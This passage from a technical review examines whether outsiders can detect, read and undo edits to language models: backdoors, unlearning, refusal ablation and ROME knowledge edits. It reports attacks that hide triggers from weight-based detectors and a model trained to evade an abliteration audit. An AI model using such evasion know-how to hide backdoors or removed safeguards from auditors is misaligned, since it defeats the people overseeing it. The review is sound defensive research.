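The second attack hid the trigger only partly. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method checks, but other tokens scored higher in other places. The method would have found the trigger if it had reported the top token from each place, but it is unknown how many false alarms this would have caused.

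The same scores can also signal that a model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger. Khilar set the detection threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate then exceeded it. Rescaling each model's changes to a standard size removed both false alarms. A detector calibrated on only one training recipe can therefore wrongly flag a clean model trained with another.

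Finding the trace doesn't remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored the base values of all the weights the method reads, the attack still worked 97% of the time. The results also cover only one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters.

### With the exact base model

The method in *Watch the Weights* is much less effective without the base model, as the previous section showed, but it covers more kinds of training when the base model is available. Across nine combinations of trigger and training method, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged between 56% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on at most about 1% of ordinary conversations.

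The method's success depended heavily on how the attacker had trained the model. For backdoors trained with LoRA, it caught every triggered response in four of the five cases. For models in which every weight could change, it caught an average of 56%, 73% or 99% of them, depending on the trigger. Among individual copies saved after the backdoor had taken hold, the rate ranged from 17% to 100%. The method probably worked better on LoRA backdoors because LoRA forces the change into a few directions, while full training can spread it over many.

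The method can also help identify what an edit does. Zhong and Raghunathan ran large collections of user conversations through several models and looked at those that pushed the activations furthest along the top singular vectors of the weight difference. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 94 of these conversations mentioned the name, compared with one to four for each of the other five models. For Zephyr after RMU unlearning, 30 mentioned "virus", compared with 7 to 18 for the others. The number of conversations run through each model varied, so the counts are only roughly comparable. The approach can reveal a topic only if it comes up in the conversations. This seriously limits its use for finding a secret trigger, but an outsider investigating a safety edit can add conversations about pathogens or hacking.

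### With no original at all

Two recent tests come closer to the situation of an outsider who has only the edited model. In the first, *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model agent read-only access to the weights of vision-language models, which take both images and text. Other agents had written backdoors directly into some of these models, changing no more than 0.023% of the weights. The auditing agent couldn't run the model or see the clean version, and it had no sample inputs. It had to answer "edited", "unedited" or "undetermined". It flagged every backdoored model and called every clean one unedited.

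According to its notes, the agent relied on several irregularities in the edited models. A few layers had unusually large norms or low-rank disturbances, while the layers around them were smooth. Some weights carried signals through channels that the model otherwise barely used. In the last part of the network, altered weights pointed towards particular output words, such as "Safe", and away from their opposites. The agent used the rest of the model as its reference, which is possible when an edit disturbs only a few places.

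The audit covered few models. Dabholkar and colleagues give no count, but they produced seven backdoored models from five originals. If the agent examined each of these once, seven detections out of seven are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The lack of false alarms on five clean models is even weaker evidence. If the true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ clean models all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which for five models stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 45%.

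The second test, from Tanveer (2026), *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, is a scanner designed to work with or without a reference model. It runs the suspect model, so it isn't purely a test of the weights. The scanner inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for abnormal activations, and checks whether the output contains something like a command to launch a program. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

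The scanner can therefore provide strong evidence of a backdoor when it finds a dangerous output, but its weaker warning is useless. Tanveer also refined the rules on these same models, so the results probably overstate how well the scanner works. The scanner has no dangerous output to find in a model that refuses more often.

The table applies the same calculation to each test that reported no false alarms. The last column gives the highest true false-alarm rate at which a test would still have at least a 5% chance of producing none.

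| Test | Clean models | Wrongly called backdoored or edited | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each model family | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Tanveer | 17 | 0 | 16% |
| Khilar, after rescaling | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 45% |

Even the best of these limits, a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, would matter to someone screening many models. Suppose 10 models in a collection of 1,000 contain a backdoor. A detector that caught all 10 would also flag about 57 clean ones. This estimate also applies only if the clean models in the test resemble those the examiner will meet later, which is doubtful given the failures with new learning rates, ranks and base models.

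### From trojans to safety edits

An outsider looking for a safety edit has a big advantage over someone looking for a trojan. A trojan's trigger can be any phrase, but a safety edit most likely concerns weapons, hacking, self-harm or a similar topic, so the outsider can check a short list of words instead of the whole vocabulary. If token scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 49,152 would have to be about 4.8 standard deviations above average to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 words chosen in advance, 3.3 would be enough. Real scores are less regular. In Khilar's experiments, clean models' scores differed 16-fold between places in the network.

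Developers of safety edits may also try less hard to hide them than trojan attackers do. The attacks that defeated trigger reading required knowing the method and training the model against it. A developer who only wants more refusals has no reason to do that, but one who wants the edit to be hard to remove might.

Some trojan detectors can miss a safety edit because they don't examine the matrices it changes. Khilar's statistic uses only matrices that read from the residual stream, because a model has to read a trigger to react to it. The refusal-strengthening edit ROSI and the unlearning method RMU change matrices that write to the residual stream, so the statistic would miss both unless someone adapted it. Zhong and Raghunathan's method examines the writing matrices, so they could test it on RMU.

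The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as abnormal. Finding a phrase that switches off a model's refusals practically proves that there is a trojan, because such a phrase has few innocent explanations. But nearly every released chat model has had safety training, so finding a request that the model refuses doesn't show that someone made a separate edit. Zhong and Raghunathan compared ordinary chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with their base models. In all three, many of the conversations that stood out were attempts to get around the model's safeguards. They suspect that the directions that picked out these conversations reflect the models' normal safety mechanisms. Finding a refusal direction in the difference between a chat model and its base model is therefore no evidence of a separate edit.

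Tanveer tested whether weight differences can be used to distinguish a malicious change from a harmless one. Three models came from the same Llama base: one with a backdoor written into three MLP matrices, one with a backdoor trained through LoRA, and one with harmless LoRA training. The test measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average.

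| Change to the base model | Matrices changed | Largest outlier, in standard deviations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor written into MLP matrices | 3 | 20.4 | yes |
| Backdoor trained through LoRA | 196 | 14.6 | yes |
| Harmless LoRA training | 196 | 14.1 | yes |

The test flagged all three models, and the two LoRA models were almost indistinguishable. The number of changed matrices distinguishes the first model from the other two. RMU also changes only three matrices, so an outsider with the exact pre-edit model could tell that the change didn't come from ordinary training. But a safety edit made by training LoRA adapters throughout the network would look much like any other fine-tune.

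In the agent audit, three of the five original models were content-moderation models, which their developers had fine-tuned to recognize unsafe images. The agent called them all unedited. This is the right answer for someone looking for tampering, but it suggests that safety training alone doesn't lead the agent to flag a model, and that the agent would miss a safety edit made by the same kind of training. It might do better with an edit as localized as RMU, but Dabholkar and colleagues tested only backdoors.

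A classifier for safety edits would need two sets of example models, all with ordinary safety training, but with the additional edit in only one set. An outsider could make these by applying known editing methods to a similar public model. Lelle's results suggest that the classifier's thresholds might not work on the suspect model if it had a different base model or the edit had a different rank. The outsider would also have to compute the statistics from whole weight matrices, since neither LoRA classifier has been shown to recognize an update after it is merged into the weights.

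## Do safety edits leave traces in a model's answers and activations?

An outsider can also run the released model and study its answers and activations. This avoids having to find a small update in a large weight matrix, because any edit that changes behaviour must change the answers to some prompts. But it is hard to know what the model would have done without the edit.

### Detecting unlearning

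Chen and colleagues studied two unlearning methods. The first was RMU, which pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction. It minimizes a weighted sum of two terms, the first computed on hazardous text and the second on ordinary text:

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}=\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation for the same text, $u$ is the random unit vector, and $c$ is a large number. The second term penalizes changes on ordinary text, but small ones can remain.

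The second method, negative preference optimization (NPO), works on the model's probabilities. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives to a hazardous text, divided by the probability the original gave it. NPO minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the text becomes less likely, the loss flattens out and training pushes less hard. If training simply minimized the log probability, it would keep pushing forever. NPO still affects the model broadly, and in these experiments it degraded answers on unrelated topics too.

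Chen and colleagues applied both methods to four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They asked each model the same questions before and after unlearning, and trained small neural networks to tell which version had produced an answer. Some networks received only the answer's text, which another language model had converted into a list of numbers. Others received the pre-logit activations, the final activations from which a model computes its scores for the next token.

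NPO was easy to detect from text alone. On Zephyr-7B the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time, whatever the topic. RMU was harder, and the result depended on the topic, the model and the classifier's training questions:

| Model after RMU | Classifier trained on | Hazardous topics | General knowledge | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | hazardous topics only | 95% | 52% | 55% |
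| Llama-3.1-8B | hazardous topics and general knowledge | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Yi-34B | hazardous topics and general knowledge | 94% | 96% | 87% |

A classifier trained only on hazardous questions probably learned to recognize the garbled answers unlearned models often give to them, which doesn't help with other questions. On general-knowledge questions, the text classifier scored only 54% for Zephyr-7B, while guessing would score 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but the four models also come from different families, so size may not be the only reason.

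Activations gave much stronger evidence. With them, the classifier usually detected RMU with more than 90% accuracy, even on unrelated questions. To locate the trace, Chen and colleagues collected the activations for many answers into a matrix, subtracted the mean and computed the SVD. They then projected each activation onto the first singular vector. After NPO, these projections shifted visibly at the final layer. After RMU, they didn't shift visibly there, but in Yi-34B they did at the output of the down-projection matrix in layer 13.

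The final layer must still contain some trace of RMU, since the classifier could detect it there. Chen and colleagues also show a two-dimensional map in which the two versions' final activations form separate clusters. The mapping method used the labels to arrange the points, so the clusters are weaker evidence than the classifier's accuracy on new questions.

### What the classifier needed from the original model

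The classifier learned from labelled answers by both versions of a model. An outsider can get such answers for Zephyr-7B, because the original and an RMU version are both public. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* compares these two models. But anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other and doesn't need a classifier. The classifier would be more useful to someone who can query a model but can't download it.

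An outsider without the original model would have to train the classifier on another model, before and after unlearning, and then run it on the suspect model. Chen and colleagues tested this transfer for RMU, using activations. Classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi worked reasonably well on the other models, but those trained on Llama transferred poorly. The outsider couldn't check whether their classifier worked on the suspect model, since they don't know whether that model was unlearned.

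Asking more questions could help, because the accuracies above are for single answers and someone with the weights can generate thousands. If a classifier were right 68% of the time on both versions and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 answers would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. But more answers wouldn't help if a classifier moved to a new model made the same mistake on nearly every answer, which may happen if, for example, the new model writes in an unfamiliar style.

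A classifier trained only on an original model and its unlearned version could also be detecting changes that any fine-tuning would cause. Like weight-based trojan detectors, it would need harmlessly fine-tuned models among its negative examples to rule this out.

### Inferring what the developer removed

Someone who knows that a model has undergone unlearning may want to know what information the developer tried to remove. Chen and colleagues could tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a question belonged to the removed topic, using statistics such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

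Deepak and colleagues tried to identify the exact question. Mou, Deepak and colleagues, in *FUMA*, a draft of the same work, describe the test in detail. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget a single question and its answer, using LoRA, and repeated this with different questions and settings to make 258 models. The attacker received a model and a list of candidate questions, exactly one of which was the target. With five candidates, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. These are the results on 101 of the models, with candidates drawn from all topics:

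| Evidence used to choose among five questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's loss on each question | 20% |
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers (71 models) | 23% |
| Size of the gradient, outside the LoRA adapter | 33% |
| Size of the gradient, all layers | 41% |
| Change in loss compared with the original model | 49% |
| Size of the gradient, inside the LoRA adapter | 79% |
| Ratio of the gradient inside the adapter to that outside | 99% |

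The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the gradient is the set of weight changes that would alter the loss fastest. Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning creates a sharp bump in the loss around the target. The loss there may still be lower than for a harder question, but the gradient is unusually large.

The best attack stayed at 98% with 1,000 candidates. In another test, the attacker started with all 2,878 questions in a dataset about celebrities, narrowed the search to three people, and then found the right question in 27 of 30 models.

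These high scores depend on seeing the adapter separately. With a merged matrix $W'=W+BA$, an outsider can compute the gradient $G$ with respect to $W'$. The gradients for the adapter's two parts are $GA^T$ and $B^TG$, so computing them requires $A$ and $B$, which the merged file doesn't reveal. The closest result for a merged release is therefore the 33% accuracy from gradients outside the adapter, which is clearly better than guessing. Mou and colleagues found that the adapter's rank made little difference and infer that the attack should also work on full fine-tuning. They didn't test that, and the attacker had a separate adapter at every rank they tried.

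A safety edit could be easier for an outsider to identify than the edit in this experiment because it usually covers a whole topic. When the developer removed 20 related questions instead of one, the right question's lead over the runner-up grew about twentyfold. But the attacker in the experiment knew that exactly one candidate was the target, while someone examining a real release wouldn't know whether the list contained any targets.

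Outsiders can learn what a developer removed from a model without recovering it. For example, an outsider who discovers that a developer removed a certain method of growing a virus learns that the developer considered it dangerous and that the original model probably knew something about it. They can look for the method elsewhere or focus their efforts on recovering it, but they still don't have it. With private data, the discovery alone can be harmful, since it may reveal that a particular person's records were in the training data. It often matters less with safety edits, because developers tend to announce that they have removed knowledge of, say, biological weapons. A list of the exact items removed would be more sensitive.

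The two leaks also require different attacks. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) presents one attack that compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning to infer whether a text was among those removed, and another that uses the weights to reconstruct the text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) describe a sign of memorized text that remains in a model's activations after its behaviour has changed, and a way to erase that sign.

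### Google's scanner for missing safety training

Other detectors look for changes to a model's refusals. Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) measures how well a model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Messenger (2026) tested it on 14 models in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*.

For each of three safety concepts, the scanner runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as questions about building a bomb and building a birdhouse. It takes the activation at the last token and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average to get a direction $\hat v$. The separation is then

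$$\text{separation}=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average positions of the prompts along $\hat v$, and $s$ is their typical spread within each group. The scanner repeats this for layers in the middle of the network and keeps the highest value. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0. This first check needs no reference model. An optional second check compares the model with a trusted baseline, and fails it if the direction's cosine similarity is 0.8 or less or if the separation has changed by 20% or more.

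Messenger describes four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Separation | Similarity to the original direction | Caught without a reference | Caught with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training missing or removed | base models, Dolphin | 0.5–1.4 | 0.38 (Dolphin-2.9) | yes | yes |
| Refusal ablation that weakens the separation | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 | as low as 0.30 | yes | yes |
| Refusal ablation that mainly turns the direction | Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 | as low as 0.70 | no | yes |
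| Fine-tuning that changes behaviour but not these activations | DarkIdol | 5.45 | nearly unchanged | no | no |

The scanner can't detect the last kind. DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama, complied with 97% of harmful test requests, but the scanner didn't flag it at any layer Messenger tried. DarkIdol's makers haven't documented how they trained it, but Messenger suggests that the training may have changed only how the last layers turn activations into words.

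The "yes" for Gemma is also doubtful, because at the layer the scanner selected, similarity was 0.83 and separation had fallen by 15%, both within the stated limits. The model would fail only if the scanner also counted the middle layers, where similarity dropped further.

Messenger estimated accuracy without the reference by leaving out each model in turn, setting the thresholds from the other 13 and classifying the one left out. The scanner got 10 of 14 right, or 71%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 42% to 92%. Seven of the models belonged in the "pass" category, so a scanner that passed everything would have scored 50%. A method that was right half the time would get at least 10 right in about 9% of such tests. The interval is too optimistic about new models, since nine of the 14 are versions of Llama 3.

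Messenger considers two of the four errors harmless. The scanner rated the ablated Llama model critical rather than warning, and it rated Mistral-7B-Instruct critical even though it is labeled an ordinary chat model. Mistral did comply with 95% of the harmful requests. If both ratings count as correct, the score rises to 12 of 14, with an interval from 57% to 98%, but this is weaker evidence because it requires rescoring after seeing the results.

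Mistral is a false alarm for someone checking whether a model was edited, because its developer released it in that state and nobody had removed anything. The two base models are also false alarms, since they never had safety training. The first check therefore measures whether a model currently separates harmful from harmless requests, and an outsider can't infer from a poor result how the model got that way.

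The separation measurement is also imprecise. When Messenger repeatedly resampled the 16 prompt pairs, the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, about the same as the passing threshold. The scanner's scores also tend to be too high because it uses the same prompts to choose the direction and measure the separation.

### An audit that compares activations and weights

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested a larger collection and combined two signals. Both require a trusted reference model.

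The first signal is the activation gap. The auditor estimates refusal directions in the reference model, measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along them in each model, and divides the suspect's result by the reference's. The ratio $\rho$ is near 1 if refusal is intact and near 0 if someone has removed it. The second signal uses the weight difference $\Delta W$ in the attention-output and down-projection matrices of the middle layers:

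$$E_1=\text{average of }\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$$

For each matrix, this fraction is the reciprocal of the stable rank, so a rank-one edit scores 1.

Hurtado compared 57 models that no longer refused harmful requests with 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. The activation gap alone had an AUC of 0.84, the weight signal had 0.90, and their sum had 0.95. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the combined audit caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. On the same collection, AMS caught 35% without a reference and 42% with one. Hurtado left out 14 models that still refused harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't show how well the audit finds edits that failed to change behaviour.

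The activation gap can miss edits by tools that remove refusal along several directions at once, because it measures only one direction per layer. The weight signal detects these edits but also responds to harmless merges. An attacker who knows how the audit works can evade both signals. Hurtado trained a small Qwen model until it looked harmless on both, even though a separate safety model classified its answers to all 20 harmful test prompts as unsafe.

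The reference model doesn't always have to be the exact model that was edited. For one ablated Qwen3 chat model, $E_1$ was 1.0 against the correct chat model and 0.77 against the pretrained base model, well above a cut-off of 0.5. The ablation was stronger in these matrices than any single direction of the chat training. This is encouraging for an outsider who has only the base model, but it is only one example, and Hurtado doesn't report how the unedited chat model scores against the same base.

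### Finding safety that someone added

Both audits look for safety that someone removed. Added safety is harder to recognize, because ordinary chat training also teaches a model to separate harmful from harmless requests. In Messenger's test, the six ordinary chat models that passed had separations from 4.55 to 8.37. A modest safety edit could easily leave a model within that range, and without a reference, AMS would then pass it.

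With a reference, AMS's second check could detect an edit that adds safety, because it reacts to a large change in either direction. Hurtado's combined score needs adjusting first, because it treats only a low $\rho$ as suspicious. An edit that strengthens refusal and raises $\rho$ above 1 therefore makes the model look less suspicious. An outsider could look for high values instead, but these don't prove that safety was added, since the Qwen model that Hurtado trained to evade the audit had a $\rho$ of 1.82.

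The weight signal is more promising because it doesn't depend on what the edit does. In one of Hurtado's checks, removing a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction left the model refusing as before, but $E_1$ was still 1.0. In another, Hurtado strengthened refusal in a model whose refusal had already been ablated. The model then refused every test request, and $E_1$ was again 1.0, but the earlier ablation could explain that score if the reference was the model from before the ablation.

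The signal also works only for concentrated edits. The safety updates that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured, with stable ranks of 40 to 100, would score only about 0.01 to 0.025. But Hurtado found high scores in six Qwen models trained with all their weights free to change, so such training doesn't always spread updates out this much. None of the 37 harmless models had undergone extra safety training, and Hurtado warns that including such models would raise the false-alarm rate. An outsider looking for safety edits would count those alarms as correct detections, but neither study measured how often they would occur.

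Unlearning may be easier to find without a reference, because the model's behaviour on other topics can serve as one. RMU makes activations for hazardous text abnormally large at one layer, so an outsider could compare activations for hazardous and ordinary text at each layer. They could also check whether the model writes fluently about most subjects but becomes incoherent when asked about pathogens. This incoherence would be missing if the developer had trained the model to say clearly that it lacks the knowledge, as LUNAR does.

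## Can an edit be located and undone from the edited model alone?

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly with knowledge edits, which change one fact that a model has learned, such as the city where an army has its headquarters. These edits are a favourable case for the outsider because they usually change only one or a few matrices, the update often has rank one, and anyone can check whether the model gives the true answer again. The unlearning method LUNAR produces almost the same kind of update, which allows a more direct test on something close to a safety edit.

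### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the representation of the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then restored one internal activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. At the last token of the name, the MLPs in the middle layers mattered most. Restoring them raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

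ROME uses the down-projection matrix of one such layer as a lookup table. The input $x_*$ is the activity of the MLP's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over random opening phrases. The output $Wx_*$ carries facts about the Space Needle to later layers. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor searches for an output $y_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The editor then changes the matrix so that it returns $y_*$ for this input and disturbs other inputs as little as possible:

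$$W'=W+\frac{(y_*-Wx_*)\,(C^{-1}x_*)^T}{x_*^{T}C^{-1}x_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_*$ gives the intended output, $W'x_*=y_*$. In this rank-one update, the column is the correction to the output, and the row determines which inputs receive it. The matrix $C$ measures how heavily ordinary Wikipedia text uses each input direction, and its inverse shifts the row away from the most heavily used directions. In a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

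Later methods modify this approach. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit does the same but restricts the update to directions not used by the knowledge it should preserve. MEND trains a separate network to propose the update.

### Reading the planted answer from the weights

Youssef and colleagues tried to read the planted answer from the edited matrix with a method they call EditScope. They always give the model the same five meaningless tokens but swap in a different edited matrix each time. They train the rest of the edited layer until the model outputs the answer planted in each matrix.

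The training set contained 600 edited matrices covering 20 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and employers. On new ROME edits, EditScope named the planted answer 99% of the time for GPT2-XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. On 11 kinds of fact missing from the training set, accuracy ranged from 87% to almost 100%. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to overfitting, since ROME makes the planted answer far more probable than an ordinary fact. AlphaEdit avoids this overfitting, and accuracy on its edits was only 2% to 3%.

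They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the matrix which kind of fact had changed. With two kinds to choose from, it was right 92% to 99% of the time. With 30 kinds, it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 3.6% for guessing.

EditScope examines a suspect matrix without the original, but training it requires the original, because each of its 600 training matrices was the clean matrix plus one edit. An outsider who holds only $W'$ can't make such examples. An outsider who also has the clean matrix can subtract it from $W'$ to get the exact update, and would need EditScope only to interpret that update, if at all.

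The outsider could try planting 600 further edits in the suspect model and training on those. But every example would then also contain the unknown edit, and the training would reward the model for ignoring it in favour of the newer one. EditScope might therefore fail to read the unknown edit. Youssef and colleagues didn't test this variant, so their results don't show that someone who has never had the clean weights can read an edit.

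### Removing the strongest components

The reversal method in the same paper needs no training. If the edit is the most prominent thing in the matrix, the SVD will place it among the first few pieces. Youssef and colleagues therefore delete the $k$ strongest pieces and keep the rest:

$$W'_{(k)}=\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{T}$$

In one example, an edit to GPT2-XL placed the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow. Removing the top 11 components made the model answer "Athens, Greece" again. The table gives the results for 310 ROME edits in each model. An answer counts as restored if the model's next token matches the original model's. The similarity column compares the direction of the update with that of the top component.

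| Model | Similarity of edit and top component | Restored with k = 1 | Best result | Planted answer remaining at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.98 | 87% | 94% (k = 11) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32% | 80% (k = 14) | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5% | 80% (k = 15) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below 0.77 | 32% | 63% (k = 13) | 26% |

In GPT2-XL the edit is far above the spectral threshold, so the top component is almost a copy of it. In Llama 3 the edit mixes with strong components that were already there. The edit's average similarity is 0.37 to the second component, 0.25 to the third and 0.29 to the fourth, all higher than its similarity to the first.

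Because the components are perpendicular, their squared similarities to the edit's direction can be added. The averages and spreads in the paper imply that the top four components of Llama 3 contain roughly 62% of the direction's squared length, and the top 15 about 78%. The reversal results are similar, with 61% of answers restored at $k=4$ and 80% at $k=15$. An edit can therefore be removed even if it isn't visible as a separate outlier, as long as it lies near the top of the spectrum.

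Removing the planted answer was easier than restoring the old one. At the best setting for GPT-J, only 2% of planted answers remained, but 20% of the original answers had not returned. The next-token test is also lenient. The original Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the reversed model continued it with "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because both continuations begin with "for". In a plainer failure, Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after the reversal.

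Youssef and colleagues measured side effects by computing the KL divergence between the original and reversed models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two match exactly. Removing 15 components reduced the divergence on the edited facts from 6.0 to 0.009 for GPT2-XL and from 10.1 to 0.6 for Llama 3. For Qwen2.5, it fell only from 9.0 to 1.5. Reversed versions of Llama 3 also scored about as well as the edited versions on six language tasks, including grammar and general knowledge. This shows that removing 15 components from one matrix did no obvious harm, although the test did not compare the reversed models with the original.

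The method recovers behaviour approximately, but it doesn't recover the original weights. Deleting $k$ components lowers the matrix's rank by $k$, so the result can't equal an original of full rank. The deleted components also contained some of what the original matrix had learned.

### Finding the layer and choosing k

An outsider can compute the formula from the edited weights alone, but needs to know which matrix to apply it to. Youssef and colleagues found that in the GPT models, a ROME update makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike, because more than 80% of the update's rows point the same way. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose from 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the kind of fact. Unedited matrices in other layers had much lower values, so an outsider could compare layers within the suspect model and wouldn't need the original. In Llama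 3, about half the update's rows point each way, and the increase in similarity disappears.

Another test partly works on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components from a weight matrix and counted how many different continuations the model produced for the same unrelated passage. Llama 3 averaged 1.36 continuations per passage with the unedited matrix and 1.84 with the edited one. For GPT-J, the averages were 1.37 and 2.46. An outsider without the unedited matrix would need another way to know whether 1.84 is normal for that layer. Other layers might serve as a baseline, but they could differ for reasons unrelated to editing.

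Knowing the editing method may help an outsider locate an edit more than any measurement would. Editing software usually comes with a default layer for each model. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses ROME to edit moral judgements, uses the default layer instead of searching for the best one. An outsider who suspects ROME could check that model's default layer first.

The choice of $k$ is a bigger difficulty. The best values in the table come from comparing each setting with the original model's answers, which the outsider doesn't have. For ROME this matters little in the GPT models, because results hardly change between $k=5$ and $k=15$. An outsider could raise $k$ until the answers settle down. But suitable values differ enormously between editing methods:

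| Editing method | Model | Best k | Answers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | 71% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 55% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 75% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% |

Removing the wrong number of components can leave most answers unrestored. For MEND edits to GPT-J, removing two components instead of one reduced the share of restored answers from 71% to 11%. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the best setting removes more than half of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. The tests of general ability covered only the removal of 15 components from one matrix, so they don't show how removing that many affects the rest of the model.

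An outsider who can guess the editing method could calibrate $k$ without the original weights. They could make a few edits of their own to the suspect model, find the value of $k$ that restores the answers it gave before those edits, and use that value for the unknown edit. Youssef and colleagues provide some support for this in tests that reversed 1,000 edits at once, with results close to those for single edits in most cases. However, they chose $k$ in those tests too by looking at the original answers.

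### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the top singular components removes every edit stored there, including any the outsider wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues try to undo only chosen edits in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026). They suppose that each edit occupies a small share of the entries in the dominant singular vectors, so that edits overlap little even when they share a component.

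Their method splits the edited matrix into a few hundred dominant components and a remainder, which stays fixed. It then attaches a gate to every entry of the dominant singular vectors:

$$\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{T}\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma_i\,(g_i\circ u_i)(h_i\circ v_i)^{T}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each gate in $g_i$ and $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 leaves its entry almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 suppresses it. The method then rescales both vectors to their original lengths, which matters for preserving the other edits.

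Since the original model is unavailable, Jiang and colleagues train the gates using a different target, the edited model with all its dominant components deleted, which is a version of the bottom-rank reversal. They adjust the gates until the model's next-token probabilities for the chosen facts resemble the target's, and they penalize changes to the layer's output at tokens other than the last one of the subject's name.

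They tested the method by trying to reverse 50 of the 100 edits in each model. The next table shows results for ROME edits from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts. The first number in each cell is the share of targeted facts for which the next token matched the original model's, and the second is the share of the other edits that survived. The last column shows results for a simpler alternative, using AlphaEdit to write the target's answers over the chosen edits.

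| Model | Delete all dominant components | Gates | Write new edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 95% / 21% | 96% / 74% | 85% / 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% / 31% | 84% / 90% | 81% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% / 31% | 76% / 84% | 76% / 91% |

The gates restored about as many answers as wholesale deletion while keeping most of the other edits. Writing new edits preserved more of the other edits than the gates did on this dataset. On ZsRE, a second set of facts, the gates preserved more in all three models. For GPT2-XL, the gates kept 77% of the other edits, while writing new edits kept 47%.

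These figures come from rephrased questions, which the researchers also used to train the gates. On the exact wording of the original edits, the share of targeted facts restored fell to 59% for GPT2-XL, 49% for Mistral and 46% for Llama 3. The planted answer is probably strongest on that wording because the editor optimized for it. Before the reversal, though, hardly any answers to these prompts matched the original model's.

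Jiang and colleagues also checked whether correcting the next token is enough. They forced edited models to begin with the original model's first token, then compared the later tokens with the original model's. Between 37% and 57% matched. Correcting the first token therefore moves the model back towards its old answer, but often doesn't reproduce it in full.

Results were much less even after 1,000 edits:

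- In GPT2-XL with AlphaEdit, reversing 50 facts restored 80% of them and kept 76% of the other edits.
- With SimIE, a variant of ROME designed for long series of edits, the gates restored 92% of the targets in the same model but kept only 36% of the rest.
- In Llama 3 with MEMIT, they restored 30% and kept 28%.

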